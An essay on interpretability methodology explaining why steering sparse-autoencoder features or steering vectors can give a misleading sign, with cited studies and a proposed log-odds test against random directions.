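Even a neutral prompt has its own next-token probabilities, which set the average logit weight that a token's own weight has to exceed. For example, "The first thing I heard was" favours words for sounds, and "I believe that" favours the beginning of a claim.

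This can make a feature appear to have a sign when it has none. Suppose a feature raises the logits of "trust" and "distrust" by the same amount, so it favours neither. On some prompt "distrust" starts at 2% and "trust" at 0.5%, and steering multiplies the odds of each against the remaining tokens by ten. "Distrust" rises to about 16% and "trust" to about 4%. Distrust now appears often in the samples, so the feature looks like a distrust feature. On a prompt where "trust" starts ahead, it would look like a trust feature.

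Small details of a prompt can matter too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the prompt that asked the model about added concepts included a trial number, which should have been irrelevant, but the number 30 reliably led the model to report a thought about apples. The researchers used only trial numbers from 1 to 10, which produced no false reports.

Some results depend less on the prompt's wording. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* repeated its evaluation of Gemma 2 2B with "Surprisingly," in place of "I think" and obtained qualitatively similar scores. This is reassuring for tests of whether steering produces a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the sign, because both prompts are open phrases and the scores measured how well the text matched the intended behaviour and how coherent it was.

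### Some features need something to modify

A feature might turn a claim into its denial, or make the writer sound doubtful about it. After a neutral prompt like "I think", there is no claim yet to deny or doubt. Function vectors have the same limitation, since one that turns a country into its capital can't do much without a country in the prompt.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a less extreme case. One feature was active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Together, these findings suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Steering on an unrelated prompt would show only the connection to war, so a researcher might describe the feature as one about armed conflict.

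The effect of the "No" features in the introspection study was interpretable because the prompt asked the model whether it detected an added thought, which made "Yes" and "No" competing answers. Some of these features are most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO", and others in idioms such as "look no further". After an open phrase, the same features might raise the score for "no", but that would not show how they affect a decision.

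### Large doses reproduce the list

When a small dose has no visible effect, increasing it may not help. *Look Before You Steer* tried doses up to 20 on features of a 9-billion-parameter model. A dose above 20 was needed to change the model's behaviour for 2.7% of the features in layer 20 and 46% of those in layer 36.

A very large steering dose reproduces the token readout on any prompt, so it would seem to confirm the sign of any direction, even a random one.

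How soon this happens depends on how long the added vector is relative to the state. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, the steered state has a cosine of 0.71 with the steering direction. If the added vector is three times as long, the cosine is 0.95, and little of the prompt's influence remains apart from what later layers add. Doses are therefore easier to compare if researchers report them relative to the state's length.

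Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend searching only doses below the point where the output clearly degenerates, for example when a few tokens take almost all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. A simple check is to steer on two unrelated prompts. If the same tokens rank highest on both, the dose is too large to test the list.

### A topic does not determine a side

Even if a moderate dose makes the model write about trust, the text may not show whether the feature promotes trust or distrust. For example, the sentence "trust is hard to earn and easy to lose" would fit either reading.

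The usual scores don't show the sign, because they measure how much of the concept is present. The AxBench concept score measures whether the steered text includes the concept. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do interpretability research, a GPT-4o judge rates each text from 0, where the concept is absent, to 4, where it dominates. A suspicious text and a confident one could both score 4 for "trust", unless the criteria for that concept specify which one counts.

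The benchmark's judge sees an unsteered text, a steered text, and a text steered with a random direction of the same length, shuffled and unlabeled. This protects against mistaking any disturbance for the concept, but the judge could still mistake the concept for its opposite.

### Steering both ways from different starting points

A small exploratory experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B shows how much the starting point can matter. To find a vector for misleading people with true statements, a software engineer new to interpretability recorded the model's states under instructions to be an honest mechanic and under instructions to be a car salesman who presents flaws as features, then took the average difference. The engineer added and subtracted this vector at various strengths while the model played a hostile, a neutral or an enthusiastic character.

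Subtracting the vector around layer 10 tended to break the hostile and enthusiastic characters, and the model went back to reporting the facts it had been given, such as battery life. Adding the vector produced dramatic, high-pressure language rather than subtle deception, and at higher strengths the text became incoherent. The engineer concluded that the vector represented something like persuasive performance, not deception. This would probably have been harder to see with only the neutral character, because a model that already reports plainly has little performance to remove.

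The evidence is limited because the vector came from five questions about car faults, the engineer labelled the outputs by eye, and most runs used random sampling without a fixed seed. The engineer also compared the vector with only one random vector of the same length, which did not have the same effect.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports a similar dependence on the starting point. Vectors built to move a model from unwanted answers to wanted ones worked on examples where the model had leaned towards the unwanted answer, but were often harmful where it already favoured the wanted one. The researchers explain that this happens because the method for building the vectors considers only where the unwanted examples should go and ignores the effect on the others. A researcher could therefore find either sign for such a vector, depending on which group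 of prompts they chose.

### When the effect reverses between prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of which test for a trait such as preferring immediate rewards. For each set, they built a steering vector by averaging the difference between the model's states on the answer that shows the trait and on the one that doesn't. They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5 and recorded the logit of the trait's answer minus the logit of the other answer. The vector's steerability is the slope of this difference as the strength increases, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait's answer.

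In both models tested, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, slopes varied widely between questions about the same trait. In many of the question sets with a low typical slope, almost half the questions had a negative slope. Competition from other tokens in the softmax can't explain the negative slopes, because the measure compares the logits of two specific answers. They must come from how later layers or the final normalisation respond to the vector.

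Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the trait's answer was labelled A or B, but for some traits the vector still worked better when that answer was A, and for others when it was B. If a test always used the same label, a preference for a letter could look like the sign of a trait.

They also inserted instructions that told the model to show more or less of the trait. Vectors built on plain prompts largely kept their order of effectiveness, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though they were weaker on average. Results from a neutral baseline therefore carry over reasonably well when comparing traits, but are a much worse guide to what will happen on a particular prompt.

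*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested whether better training prompts would help. Vectors built from each type of prompt raised the average logit difference, but 29% to 43% of individual samples still moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable sets, around half did.

In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025), the first author of that paper, looked for the causes and found that steering was more reliable when the pairs of states behind a vector differed in similar directions and when the two kinds of state were well separated along the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no relationship between the size of the difference and steering performance across 50 behaviours. These results are compatible because the differences can vary a lot between examples even when the average difference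 is large. Braun suggests that the right steering strength may vary from prompt to prompt, and that the direction for a behaviour may change with context.

If 40% of prompts move the wrong way, a test on one prompt gives the wrong sign 40% of the time. Taking the majority over 25 independent prompts reduces this to about 15%, and over 100 prompts to about 2%. If half of prompts move the wrong way, no number of prompts will determine the sign, because the feature has no general sign.

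In some cases the reversal is consistent. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) searched the outputs of individual attention heads for vectors that point towards texts with a concept but suppress the concept when added. They found such vectors for all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B scored a text that showed wealth-seeking above one that didn't 97% of the time. Yet the model's tendency to choose wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as more of the vector was added.

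The texts that activate a learned feature cannot establish its sign. A feature that is active on trusting text may promote trust or be part of a mechanism that suppresses it. Torop and colleagues searched for the strongest inverted vectors, so their examples do not show how common such vectors are.

They also found a way to predict the sign without generating any text. They steered one head on a question and checked whether later heads that detect the concept moved towards or away from it. Among 90 vectors, half inverted, this response had the same sign as the steering effect 81% of the time. They then applied it to a standard method that steers many heads at once, using doses from −10 to +10 to choose each head's sign. Reversing the heads with a negative response improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The other three were all on Qwen.

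Other effects go in the same direction whether a vector is added or subtracted. In the introspection study, the features that favour "No" were most active without steering and became less active when the researchers steered strongly in either direction. Strong steering with either sign therefore makes "No" less likely, which helps explain why some vectors and their opposites both led the model to report an added concept.

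### A better procedure

A more reliable test uses prompts on which the feature is naturally active and the text could continue toward either side of the concept. For the trust feature, a researcher could collect around 100 passages where it is moderately active and cut each one off at a point where either "trust" or "distrust" could come next. Before steering, the researcher would also choose two opposed sets of tokens, such as "trust" and "confidence" against "distrust" and "suspicion".

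If the feature's activation on a passage is a, a dose of −a ablates it and a dose of +a doubles it. Both doses are tied to the feature's natural strength, and the negative one never takes the feature's contribution below zero. At each dose α the researcher records the log-odds between the two sets,

L(α) = log(P_trust / P_distrust)

where each P is the total probability of the tokens in a set. Two numbers then summarise the result:

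S = [L(+a) − L(−a)] / 2

E = [L(+a) + L(−a)] / 2 − L(0)

S measures how far the two doses push in opposite directions, and E measures how far they push in the same direction. The sign of S is the sign of the feature on that prompt, but it means little if E is as large as S.

The three-token example shows why log-odds are a better measure than probabilities. On prompt A, doses of +1 and −1 change the log-odds of "danger" against "safe" from 0 to +2 and −2, because the two tokens' logit weights differ by 2. S is therefore 2 and E is 0. If we use the probability of "danger" instead, S is 0.24 and E is 0.20, because the probability has much more room to rise than to fall.

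Repeating the measurements on 99 random directions of the same length shows how large S can be by chance. A random direction is as likely as its reverse, so the average S over many of them should be close to zero. If the feature's S is larger in magnitude than that of all 99 random directions, the probability of that by chance is about 1%. The researcher then averages S over all the passages and reports how many had the opposite sign.

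Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but none of the studies in the table combines them all for SAE features.

| Step | Existing test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate where the feature is active | Liu and Deng; Cho and colleagues | Liu and Deng gave no signs, and Cho and colleagues tracked one token and not two opposed sets |
| Subtract where the behaviour is present | *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* | One feature in one model |
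| Use moderate doses of both signs | Tan and colleagues; Torop and colleagues | Both used steering vectors, not SAE features |
| Measure log-odds between opposed answers | Tan and colleagues; Braun | Pairs of single tokens, not sets |
| Compare with random directions of equal length | *SAEScientist-Bench* | The judge scored the presence of a concept, not its side |
| Average over many prompts | Tan and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions only |

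### Costs and remaining failures

Testing one feature with 100 passages, two doses and 100 directions (the feature and 99 random ones) takes 20,000 runs of the model, plus 100 without steering. Testing every feature in an SAE with 16,000 features would take about 320 million runs, while a single matrix multiplication gives the token readouts of all of them. The procedure is realistic only for features whose sign matters, such as those that someone plans to steer with.

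Choosing the passages is also difficult. Some features have no known activating text, and others may be active only where the model already clearly favors one side. Passages that activate a trust feature usually activate related features too. If those have similar effects, or if later layers compensate for the feature's removal, ablation will understate what the feature does. Doubling the activation is also risky, because steering can worsen results on examples that already lean the intended way.

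Log-odds at the next token also miss polarity that depends on a separate word, as in "did not trust", unless the sets include words like "not", which have many other uses. They also miss features that act through attention to influence a word twenty tokens later. A researcher could score longer continuations with a judge that has to decide which side a text favours, but this brings back the problems with sampling rare text.

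Some features will have no measurable effect at their natural strength. Increasing the strength until an effect appears would bring back the problem of reproducing the token list, so the correct result for these features is that the test found no sign. Others will favour trust on 70 passages and distrust on 30. Reporting that split is more accurate than calling them trust features, and the 30 exceptions may show what the sign depends on.
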